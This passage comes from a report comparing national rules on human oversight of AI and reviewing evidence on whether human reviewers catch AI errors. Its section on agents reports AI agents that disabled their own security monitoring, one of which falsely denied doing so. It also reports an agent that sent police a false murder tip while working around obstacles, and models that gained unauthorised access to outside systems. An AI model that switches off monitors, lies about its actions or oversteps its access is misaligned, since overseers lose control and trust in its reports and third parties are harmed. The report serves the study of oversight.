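The Italian tenant might never learn whether the judge used AI, because Article 15 does not require her to tell the parties, although his lawyer must tell him about any AI the lawyer uses. Until the EU Act fully applies, the justice ministry must authorise AI in the ordinary courts. This gives some control beforehand, but it also lets a government department decide which tools judges may have. The judiciary's governing council (CSM) responded with its *Raccomandazioni sull'uso dell'intelligenza artificiale nell'amministrazione della giustizia* (2025), which are based on legality, transparency, proportionality and autonomy in decision-making.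 Galgani (2026), in *Il legislatore italiano dinanzi all’IA nel cd. “dominio Giustizia”*, still finds deep uncertainty about how to interpret and apply the law.

Reserving a decision for a judge is much stricter than giving people a right to human review. Suppose the landlord and the tenant both want the software to decide, because they would get a ruling tomorrow instead of in two years. In Brazil, neither would have to use the right to a human review. In Italy, a judge would still have to decide, even if the software were proven to make fewer mistakes. That requirement is easy to defend when somebody has to decide whether a witness is telling the truth, but harder to defend for an undisputed unpaid invoice, where the judge would only sign the ruling and the parties would wait longer for it.

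| Country and status | Wording | Who must comply | Systems covered | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea: in force since January 2026 | "Human management and supervision" | Companies that supply AI or build it into their products and services | High-impact systems in listed fields | Order to stop or correct; fine of up to 30 million won for disobeying; grace period until January 2027 |
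| Brazil: bill, passed by the Senate in December 2024 | "Effective human supervision"; right to human review | Developers, distributors and deployers | Principle: AI systems generally; right to review: high-risk systems | Fines of up to 50 million reais for each infringement |
| Italy: in force since October 2025 | The decision is "always" for the judge or doctor; officials remain solely responsible | Judges, doctors, officials and other professionals | Any AI system they use in these roles | No separate fine; appeal, liability or disciplinary action |
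| Vietnam: in force since March 2026 | AI "shall not replace human authority and responsibility" | Providers, deployers and officials | Principle: all systems; specific duties: mainly high-risk systems | Administrative or criminal penalties; deployer compensates for damage from high-risk systems |
| Peru: in force since January 2026, in stages until 2029 | Systems must be subject to human supervision; staff can stop, correct or invalidate decisions | Public bodies; private developers and deployers | Principle: all systems in scope; specific duty: high-risk systems in certain sectors | No fines in the regulation; referral to the Comptroller General or other authorities |

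## Countries that rely on guidance and on rules for government use

Japan and Singapore also want people to stay in control of AI, but they advise companies on how to do this rather than impose a general duty. The federal governments of the United States and Canada have binding rules on human oversight for their own departments. China combines ethical norms for everyone with close state control of AI companies. Chile's government has looked to the United States and Singapore as models.

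### Japan's duty to cooperate

Japan's parliament passed an AI law on 28 May 2025. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the government had signalled a preference for strong regulation in early 2024, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* calls the resulting law an "innovation-first" blueprint.

Japan's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (Japanese Law Translation, 2025) defines AI as technology that substitutes for human cognition, inference and judgement. It has no article on who should supervise AI. Under Article 7, companies that develop, sell or use AI are to "endeavor" to become more efficient through active use of AI, and they "must cooperate" with government measures. The first duty encourages companies to use more AI, whether or not anyone oversees it.

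Most of the other duties fall on the state. Chambers and Partners' *AI Regulation in Japan* describes many provisions as foundational guidelines for national and local government. Article 13 requires the government to issue guidelines that follow international norms. Article 16 requires it to analyse cases in which AI harmed people's rights and then give companies guidance and advice. The law contains no fines and no power to order a company to change a system.

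The advice on human control is in the AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries first published in April 2024. The first of the guidelines' ten principles is that AI should be human-centred. Under this principle, developers, providers and business users should respect human dignity and individual autonomy, and watch for AI that manipulates people's decisions. A lawyer could argue that a company that ignores official guidelines is failing to "cooperate" under Article 7, but even if a court agreed, the law attaches no consequence to the failure.

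If the letting agency with the chatbot were in Osaka, a rejected tenant could report it. Officials could study her case and advise the agency to let staff reopen refusals, but the agency could carry on as before.

### Choosing how much human involvement a use needs

Singapore's advice is more practical. The 2020 edition of its Model AI Governance Framework gives companies a method for deciding how closely people should be involved in a decision. The company considers what harm a wrong decision could do, rates the severity and probability of that harm on a grid, and then chooses among three arrangements for human involvement.

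Under Singapore's framework, a company may choose to have a human in the loop, on the loop (which Singapore calls "over the loop") or out of the loop. With a human out of the loop, the system decides and nobody can override it. Singapore treats this as a legitimate choice, although the EU's expert group did not list it among its modes of oversight. The framework's example is an online shop that recommends products. A bad recommendation does little damage because customers decide for themselves what to buy, so the shop can leave the system alone even if it is often wrong.

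Suppose a hospital in Singapore applies the method to three uses of AI and estimates the error rates from a trial.

| Use | Harm if the system is wrong | Estimated errors | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing appointment reminders | A message arrives at an awkward hour | 1 in 5 | Out of the loop |
| Ordering the list for planned hip operations | Extra weeks of pain, though staff can still move the patient up | 1 in 30 | Over the loop: a coordinator watches the list and corrects it |
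| Ordering patients with suspected cancer | A delay that may cost a life | 1 in 200 | In the loop: a doctor confirms every place |

The rarest error gets the most human attention because it is the worst. If the hospital sees a thousand patients with suspected cancer in a year and a doctor spends six minutes reviewing each case, the reviews take 100 hours and give the doctor a chance to catch about five mistakes. Most hospitals would think that worthwhile. Reviewing 20,000 reminders at the same pace would take 2,000 hours and prevent nothing worse than an inconvenient text message.

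The hip operations are harder to place. The grid has only high and low severity, and several weeks of pain could count as either. A second hospital might put a doctor in the loop for these operations too, and the framework gives no basis for calling either hospital wrong. Under the framework, companies should also consider other factors, including whether the harm is reversible, whether people can obtain redress, and whether human involvement is feasible, which it isn't in high-speed financial trading, for example. Considering feasibility is sensible, but it can leave the fastest systems with the least oversight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to make oversight possible however fast the system is.

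A bigger weakness is that the hospital supplies all the estimates. It saves money by rating an error as mild or rare, and no one outside the hospital has to check the rating.

### Guidance for AI agents

The grid suits a system that makes one kind of decision. An AI agent takes many different steps, some trivial and some serious, so a single rating would be too strict for most of its work or too lax for the rest. On 22 January 2026, Singapore launched a separate framework for agents, which builds on the 2020 one and is the first of its kind in the world, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

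Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* summarises the four steps in Singapore's framework for AI agents. Companies should assess the risks and limit an agent's powers, make humans accountable at critical points, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and inform and train its users. Critical points include actions that are hard to undo, such as making a payment or permanently deleting data.

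A hospital could let an agent read the surgeons' calendars and propose new dates for operations without asking anyone. The agent would need a coordinator's approval to cancel an operation, and it would have no access to the payroll system, which it doesn't need. The hospital would then be rating individual actions much as it previously rated whole systems.

Singapore's framework for agentic AI applies to agents that companies buy as well as those they build. Marketing-Interactive's *IMDA sets guardrails for agentic AI with new framework* stresses that humans remain ultimately accountable for what agents decide, but CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes the framework as a best-practice guide. A company can follow its advice and name an accountable manager, but the guide does not give a patient the right to sue that manager if an agent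 cancels their operation.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada also matches human involvement to risk, but it sets in advance what each level of risk requires. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to federal departments that use software to make decisions about clients or to help officials make them. New systems have had to comply since April 2020.

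A Canadian government department must complete a questionnaire and publish the results before it uses a system. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, the 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points in total, and the share of those points a system receives determines its impact level.

| Level | Share of maximum score | Likely effects of a decision | Who may decide |
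|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; brief and reversible | The system, without direct human involvement |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | The system, without direct human involvement |
| III | 51–75% | High; lasting and hard to reverse | A human must make the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible | A human must make the final decision |

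At the upper two levels, people must also take part at specific points before the final decision. The head of the department must approve a level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, must approve a level IV system.

The last column of the table follows the directive before the government amended it on 24 June 2025 (Government of Canada, *Progress on AI in government*). The amendments proposed in Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) kept the dividing line between levels II and III, and the 2026 explanation of the questionnaire still ties the extent of human involvement to the level.

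The scoring can move a system across that line. Suppose a department builds software to assess claims for a disability pension, and its risk score is 90 points, or 53% of the maximum. That puts the software at level III, so an official has to decide every claim. The department also answers 41 questions about what it has done to reduce the risks, such as consulting experts, checking the data and protecting privacy. If it earns at least 62 of the 77 points available for these measures, it may deduct 15% from its risk score. The score then falls to 76.5 points, or 45%, and the software may refuse claims by itself.

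Some of that is reasonable, since a department that has tested its data thoroughly probably needs fewer officials to catch mistakes. But a department also earns points for a privacy assessment, which doesn't help a claimant whose medical report the software misread.

Departments that don't know the answer to a question are told to choose the option with the lowest score, so a department can get a lower rating by knowing less about its own system. The weights are also open to dispute, since the questions about impact carry at most 52 points, fewer than the 55 for data. A system with the highest possible score for its impact and for the type of decision would still be at level II if it scored nothing elsewhere.

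Outsiders can spot some of these problems because the results are public. At least one outside expert has to review any system at level II or above, and the department has to publish the review or a summary. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers systems that support a decision at any stage, even if an officer makes the final one, so a department can't avoid it by adding a person to the process.

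The 2024 proposal would also have departments record every human override of a system and use those records to find faults. The impact levels don't address officials who sign refusals without reading them, since each signature still counts as a human's "final decision", but a log with no overrides would at least prompt someone to ask why.

### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to adopt AI faster and to control its riskier uses. Its memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), defines an AI system as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety, including their access to housing, credit, jobs and government services. A system can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees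 the decision.

For these uses, agencies must test the system beforehand, assess its impact, monitor it and train the staff who work with it. They must ensure "human oversight, intervention, and accountability" that suits the use and, where practicable, a fail-safe. A person doesn't need to approve every action, and the memorandum gives the example of a safety mechanism that has to act immediately to prevent harm. People affected by a decision should have timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". Agencies had a year to document these measures, and they must stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't meet the requirements.

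An agency's chief AI officer can waive one of these requirements if meeting it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver every year, report it to the budget office within 30 days and normally publish a summary. Small, short pilot projects are exempt, though people should be able to opt out of them when possible. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the rules on high-impact AI.

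It also excludes software that only follows rules written by people. If a federal agency used a program to refuse housing assistance to everyone with savings above a fixed limit, the program would not count as AI, and the memorandum would not require human review. The Canadian directive expressly includes rules-based systems. The American exclusion is easier to justify for simple calculations than when the rules are complicated or the program reads the wrong bank account.

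The Trump administration replaced a Biden-era memorandum with this one but kept much of its substance. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology told the IAPP that agencies could build on their existing work. This is fairly good evidence that human oversight of the state's own AI can survive a change to a government that dislikes regulating companies.

In a footnote, the Office of Management and Budget states that the rules bind only agencies and give no rights to anyone outside government. An applicant who does not get the human review the rules describe therefore has to rely on some other law.

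### Colorado's second attempt

The United States has no general federal law on AI, so rules for companies come mostly from the states. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad AI law that would have required companies to guard against discrimination by high-risk systems, but it never took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that, after delays, the law was due to start on 30 June 2026, but a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April. On 14 May the governor signed a narrower replacement, which *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes as focused on transparency and consumer rights.

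The replacement covers software that materially influences important decisions about people in areas such as hiring, lending, health care and housing. After a refusal, the company has 30 days to explain the software's role in plain language. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the person can then correct wrong data and request "meaningful human review". Like the UK's 2025 Act, the replacement leaves most companies free to automate and relies on the affected person to object.

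The rejected tenant would have a better claim if the letting agency were in Denver rather than Osaka, because its chatbot made the decision and Colorado's law covers housing. She could ask for a person to read her answer about the noise. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the agency would only have to offer a review if that were commercially reasonable. An agency with forty applicants could hardly argue that a review is commercially unreasonable, but a lender with a million refusals might. If the agency ignored her, she could not sue under this law, because only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

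The text published by the Colorado General Assembly also excludes tools that an individual uses solely to summarise or organise information for human review of administrative processing. A recruiter who used a chatbot to summarise CVs could try to rely on this exclusion. If the summary left out an applicant's forklift licence, the applicant would be no better off than if a ranking tool had missed it.

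The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that a lawsuit by xAI, the company that develops the chatbot Grok, could delay it, but *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave that date on 20 November. The attorney general published draft rules in October and promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, replied that such a promise is not binding and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. If the state preferred to phase in the duties, he wanted the most important ones, such as human review, to come first.

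California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. They apply only if software replaces human involvement. According to Zweifel-Keegan, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The test does not mention time, but ten seconds seems too short to analyse an application.

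Federal politicians have meanwhile tried to stop states from regulating AI. A 2025 budget bill included a ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and threatening some states with the loss of broadband funding. In the order, he criticised Colorado's 2024 law by name. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Colorado's new law will stand unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

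### What "controllable" means in China

Chinese policy includes one of the strongest statements of human control anywhere. In September 2021, an expert committee set up by the science ministry issued ethical norms for AI. Under these norms, people should be free to decide for themselves, refuse an AI service, leave an interaction with AI at any time and shut a system down. The norms also state that AI should always remain under human control and that humans should bear ultimate responsibility for it. Taken literally, the right to refuse goes further than Recital 27 of the EU's AI Act, but the norms set no penalties.

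Chinese officials also use the word for "controllable", *kekong*, in a second sense. They have long asked for "secure and controllable" technology, meaning technology that resists attack, does not depend on foreign suppliers and stays under the authorities' supervision. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024 and revised a year later, combines both meanings. The risks it covers range from faulty models and leaked data to threats to national security and AI that humans can no longer control.

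China's binding rules lean towards state control. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Under these rules, an official can have an answer about politics changed much more easily than a user can have a loan refusal reconsidered. A chatbot that steers users away from forbidden subjects is under human control, but it leaves those users with less agency.

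China's 2021 data protection law lets people demand an explanation of automated decisions that greatly affect them and refuse decisions made by software alone. This protection resembles Article 22 of the GDPR and does not depend on the ethical norms.

### The case for guidance and its critics

In Japan and Singapore, officials mainly give advice. In Canada and the United States, a central office supervises other departments. Canada's Treasury Board can apply any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows. None of the four countries requires a regulator to act when someone complains that a company's system was beyond human control.

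Supporters argue that guidance keeps up with the technology. Singapore issued its guidance on AI agents in January 2026, while the EU's oversight duty, which the Commission proposed in 2021, will not apply to recruitment software until December 2027. Colorado replaced its first AI law before any company had to comply with it. But guidance is quick partly because it isn't binding, and companies don't have to report whether they follow Singapore's framework, so it is difficult to tell whether issuing it quickly has protected anyone.

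They also argue that guidance fits each sector better. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) praises an approach that sets guardrails while leaving space for innovation. The three hospital uses support this, since a uniform rule would have wasted doctors' time on reminders or neglected the cancer patients. But Canada's binding directive also varies human involvement with risk, so flexibility is a weak reason for making the rules voluntary.

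Rules for government use of AI can also influence companies. Anex-Ries expects the American memorandum to guide firms that sell AI to agencies. A supplier that builds an override for a federal customer has little reason to remove it for a private one, although the private customer may never let its staff use it.

Critics object that these measures give the affected person no remedy, which is largely true against private companies. At most, a court deciding an ordinary negligence claim might treat official guidance as the standard a careful company would have met. People can often challenge government decisions, however, under other laws. If software refuses a Canadian's pension claim, she can usually appeal and then go to court. The directive requires the department to tell her about these options and explain the refusal, which helps her contest it.

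## Whether human overseers catch the errors of AI systems

Canada requires an official to make the final decision when a system is risky enough, Peru requires trained supervisors, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses automation bias among overseers. Lawmakers who write such rules assume that a person who can intervene will do so when it matters. Researchers have tested this assumption for decades, and most of their results cast doubt on it.

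### What 41 policies took for granted

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) covers 41 documents on how people should oversee the algorithms governments use. More than half were laws or bills, and the rest included official guidance, manuals and court cases. Twenty restricted fully automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasized officials' freedom to depart from the algorithm, and seven included calls for "meaningful" human involvement. Policymakers rarely cited evidence that these approaches work. When they did cite research, they usually expressed doubts about oversight.

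Green then compared the policies with studies of how people use algorithms. Judges in several parts of the United States often rejected an algorithm's advice to release defendants before trial, so more people stayed in jail. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police officers in London, by contrast, relied too heavily on live facial recognition, judging its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. Telling overseers to be more sceptical of algorithms would have helped the officers, but it might have made the judges' decisions worse.

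The usual remedies did little better in these studies. Explanations sometimes led people to trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong. Automation bias persisted after training and even after explicit instructions to check the system. Green traces the problem to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation: an agency buys software because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to check its predictions, which can be harder than making their own.

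He also finds the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 ruling on risk scores circular, because the court upheld one man's sentence by reasoning that the judge would have imposed it without the score. A score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and if it does, it needs a better safeguard than the judge's discretion.

Green proposes assuming that human oversight is ineffective until a public agency proves otherwise. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, the agency would have to justify in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The evidence would come from laboratory tests, first with ordinary people and then with the officials who would use the system. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan, and the agency would keep monitoring the officials after adopting the algorithm.

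Green's argument is convincing against policies that cite no evidence, but less convincing as a case that oversight cannot work. He treats the possible gains from better design as an open question. He also cites a counterexample in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many errors of a tool that helps them choose which families to investigate, perhaps because they knew things about the families that the tool did not use.

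### Recruiters and bankers who ignored the warning

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight with people who hire and lend for a living. First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany did timed sums and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out both.

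In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from the two countries chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs to hire or lend to. Of them, 460 decided alone, 474 saw a fair model's grades and 477 saw a generic model's grades. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had actually done. The researchers told the third group that relying on the generic model could lead them to discriminate.

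The professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone had favoured women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic model. The generic model also biased choices against Italians, and the fair model did not remove the existing nationality bias.

The professionals did not follow the AI blindly. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either model. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute the behaviour to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. This is arguably more worrying for regulators, because a discriminatory system changed the outcome even among people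 who rejected many of its recommendations.

Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that overseers overrode the models partly to suit their own prejudices. The data support a weaker claim, that oversight allowed existing prejudices to affect decisions but didn't amplify them. The professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about equally whether they had a fair model, a generic model or no model.

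The setting was artificial, since nobody met the applicants and the job was to add up numbers. But follow-up interviews with thirteen of the professionals found that they saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even where these conflicted with their own idea of fairness. A recruiter with this attitude would leave a ranking alone even after noticing that her company's software prefers men. The problem is probably worse in real offices.

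### When a person makes a good system worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

To compare results across tasks as different as diagnosing patients and spotting fake reviews, the study used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average results divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

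For oversight, the average matters less than whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination outperformed both people alone and the AI alone when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

One of the pooled studies shows both effects with the same kind of screen and an equally accurate AI. In judging whether a thousand hotel reviews were fake or genuine, the AI alone would make 270 mistakes, people alone 450, and people using the AI 310, which is 40 more than the AI alone. In classifying a thousand pictures of birds, the AI alone would make 270 mistakes, people alone 190, and people using the AI 100. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI.

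These experiments are now dated, since nearly all of them involved older kinds of AI. In October, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) published a new analysis in *AutoAnalysis* that is limited to generative AI and covers almost none of the same studies.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Size | 370 results from 106 experiments | 1,955 results from 420 papers |
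| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The last figure rests on only 171 results, because most researchers did not test the AI by itself. AI agents also did the searching, reading and extraction for the new analysis, with small checks by its human authors, so it may contain unnoticed mistakes. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to be published, so it probably omits the newest models. This delay is unlikely to make AI look better than it is. If newer models beat people at more tasks, more human reviewers will be in the same position as those who judged the hotel reviews.

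Both analyses count every mistake equally and average over very different tasks. They are good evidence against assuming that a reviewer improves every system, but they can't show whether a particular hospital's doctors improve its waiting list.

### Ten thousand decisions

A hospital or a bank can work out how human review changes the number of errors if it knows three numbers: the system's error rate, the share of errors that reviewers catch, and the share of correct decisions that they wrongly reverse. Suppose a system makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 5% wrong, which is 500 errors and 9,500 correct decisions. Reviewers check every decision, catch 30% of the errors and wrongly reverse 1% of the correct decisions.

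The reviewers correct 150 errors but turn 95 correct decisions into errors, so the review reduces the number of errors by 55, to 445. Almost two in five of the 245 decisions they change were originally correct.

The outcome depends heavily on how good the system was to begin with.

| System's error rate | Errors before review | Errors caught | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
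| 10% | 1,000 | 300 | 90 | 790 |
| 5% | 500 | 150 | 95 | 445 |
| 3.2% | 320 | 96 | 97 | 321 |
| 1% | 100 | 30 | 99 | 169 |

The same reviewers would raise the error rate of a system that is wrong 1% of the time to 1.7%. Review reduces the number of errors only if the error rate times the share of errors caught is larger than the rate of correct decisions times the share wrongly reversed. These reviewers therefore reduce errors only when the system's error rate is above 0.01 ÷ (0.30 + 0.01), or about 3.2%. To avoid increasing the number of errors in the system with 100 errors, they would have to catch at least 99 of them or wrongly reverse no more than about 0.3% of the correct decisions.

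If a supplier improves its software enough, reviewers who work exactly as before can start to do harm. Few organisations would notice, because they would still see the reviewers making corrections.

Counting errors equally is sometimes a mistake. Suppose that wrongly refusing a sick person treatment does five times as much damage as wrongly approving it for someone who doesn't need it. Suppose also that reviewers catch only wrong refusals and add only wrong approvals. Reviewing the 1% system then prevents 150 units of damage and causes 99, so the review is worth keeping even though it increases the total number of errors.

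Choosing which decisions to review can help more than putting more effort into review. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 decisions are refusals, and these contain 400 of the 500 errors. Reviewers who look only at refusals catch 120 errors and introduce 16 new ones, which leaves 396 errors across all the decisions. That is fewer than remain when reviewers look at everything, and it takes a fifth of the work.

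### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

In 2014 Poland's public employment offices introduced a nationwide tool to sort unemployed people by their "employment potential", according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. A frontline worker interviewed each person at a computer, which then assigned one of three profiles. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* notes that the offices profiled everyone registered as unemployed. According to HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, 2% of people received the first profile, 65% the second and 33% the third. The profile determined which kinds of help a person could apply for.

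The interview was less open than it seemed, because the clerk had to record the main obstacle to returning to work by picking one of 22 set answers. If someone was caring for a sick parent, had no car and had just lost a professional licence, the clerk could record only one main obstacle.

Clerks could change the computer's result, but reportedly did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. They may have been right to leave most results alone, but such a low rate limits how many errors they can have corrected. If the tool put 5% of people in the wrong profile, clerks who changed 1% of the results corrected at most a fifth of the errors. The actual error rate is unknown, and it is hard to define an error for a category like "employment potential". Clerks may also have influenced some profiles earlier, by choosing which of the 22 answers to enter, which would not appear in a count of formal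 changes.

The consequences for the unemployed are better documented. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that profiling shut many people out of employment programmes and denied them a right of appeal, so if the clerk missed a mistake, nobody else was likely to find it. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, studied statistics from 100 labour offices and interviewed officials and unemployed people. It recommended letting people appeal against their category. Poland has since abandoned the system, but for several years a human reviewer was the main protection for unemployed people.

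### Agents that act before anyone looks

A Polish clerk at least saw the profile before it took effect, but an AI agent can finish a task while its overseer is away. The agent may also be able to change the tools people use to monitor it.

OpenAI described two such cases in October 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). An agent that was repairing software switched off automatic alerts to the company's security team because it misapplied an earlier instruction not to send messages, which concerned another part of its work. A second agent removed a monitoring connection while moving a program and falsely told the user that it had not. Both had considered whether to keep the safeguards but interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI thinks this may be a harmless form of excessive persistence but has no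 satisfying explanation yet. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had also seen several other cases in which agents launched software with the monitoring off.

The false denial is the most serious part for anyone overseeing an agent. A recruiter who doubts a ranking can check the CV, which the ranking software didn't write, but a user whose only record is the agent's own account has to rely on the system she is supposed to be checking. Overseers therefore need records that the agent cannot alter.

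Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published that month, covers a different set of cases: Claude's actions on real websites during tests and internal work, including sites run by US government agencies. In July, a version of Claude practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until the company told them in October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) adds that the police criticised the company for taking two months to report it.

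Anthropic considers the real-world effects of these cases minimal. It attributes most of them to "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle when it cannot finish a task as given. Persistence is useful in an agent, except when the obstacle is a safeguard.

People cannot read everything that AI agents do. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work after some of the models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million records, which Anthropic's model Claude then reviewed more closely. At five minutes per record, this would have taken one person more than 400 years of full-time work. An earlier, narrower search had missed a group of records that contained one of the four known incidents. Using AI to review AI is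 probably unavoidable at this scale, but people then have to test the reviewing system too.

Overseers may also catch an error too late. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that an agent may already have completed an action by the time the monitor identifies a concern, and that stopping the agent doesn't undo what it did. For a payment or a false report to the police, oversight has to come before the action, as Singapore's framework for agents recommends.

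Both companies discovered and published these cases themselves, and a few incidents among millions of tasks don't establish an error rate. But the cases show that the three numbers in the arithmetic are not enough for agents, because an overseer who would recognise 30% of errors on sight may never see some of the errors an agent makes.

### Better screens, training and tests

Supporters of human oversight reply that most of the studies tested bad oversight. They argue that someone who has a few seconds to judge a recommendation and gets no feedback will do badly, and that a careful employer would arrange the work differently.

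Green reports some evidence that people work better with an algorithm if they have to make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. In the supermarket chain, the recruiter could rate thirty randomly chosen CVs before seeing their ranks. If one of them belonged to the woman in 412th place, the recruiter would easily notice the gap between the two ratings. Rating CVs first makes each review slower, so a chain with 900 applicants could do it only for a sample.

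Dividing the work may also help. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. For example, a hospital's software could calculate how long each patient has waited and how fast the disease usually progresses, while the doctor judges only what the records leave out, such as whether the patient lives alone. The finding is a correlation, so other differences between the experiments may explain it.

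Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis, people who received them gained more from the AI. This might be because language models' explanations are written in ordinary sentences. But people can gain from an AI simply by following its advice more often, so the result doesn't show that explanations help them catch its mistakes.

Experience alone does not seem to be enough to teach overseers to catch AI errors. An article in The Parliament Magazine reports an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment complained that they never found out whether they or the AI had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving overseers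 data on their own performance and clear guidelines on when to override a recommendation. A bank could provide such data fairly easily for the loans it grants, since it later learns who repaid, but this is much harder for the applicants it refuses.

Walter (2023) argues in a policy brief that organisations should use human monitors only where tests have proved that they prevent harm in the case at hand. The article in The Parliament Magazine proposes making such tests compulsory. It accepts that oversight sometimes works, as when human operators take over from a self-driving car that is getting into danger.

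A useful test has to measure both how often reviewers miss errors and how often they reverse correct outputs. The "forced error" mode that Spain's supervision agency recommends would measure how many planted errors a recruiter catches, but a recruiter who rejected every output would get a perfect score, so the test also needs many correct outputs. Even if a recruiter accepts all 100 correct outputs in a test, her true rate of wrong reversals could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, reviewers who catch 30% of the errors in a system with a 5% error rate would fix 150 errors and add 285 for every 10,000 outputs.

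Small tests give unreliable estimates of the share of errors an overseer catches. A recruiter who finds fourteen of twenty planted errors scores 70%, but her real detection rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 46% and 88%. A large bank can run tests big enough to narrow this range, but a small clinic would probably have to rely on tests that the supplier ran with other organisations' staff.

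### Someone to answer for the decision

Another argument for human reviewers is that someone should answer for the decision, even if review may not improve accuracy. The experiments could not measure the value of this accountability, because researchers chose tasks with a correct answer, such as naming a bird, rather than questions without one, such as whether a wheelchair ramp counts as hardship.

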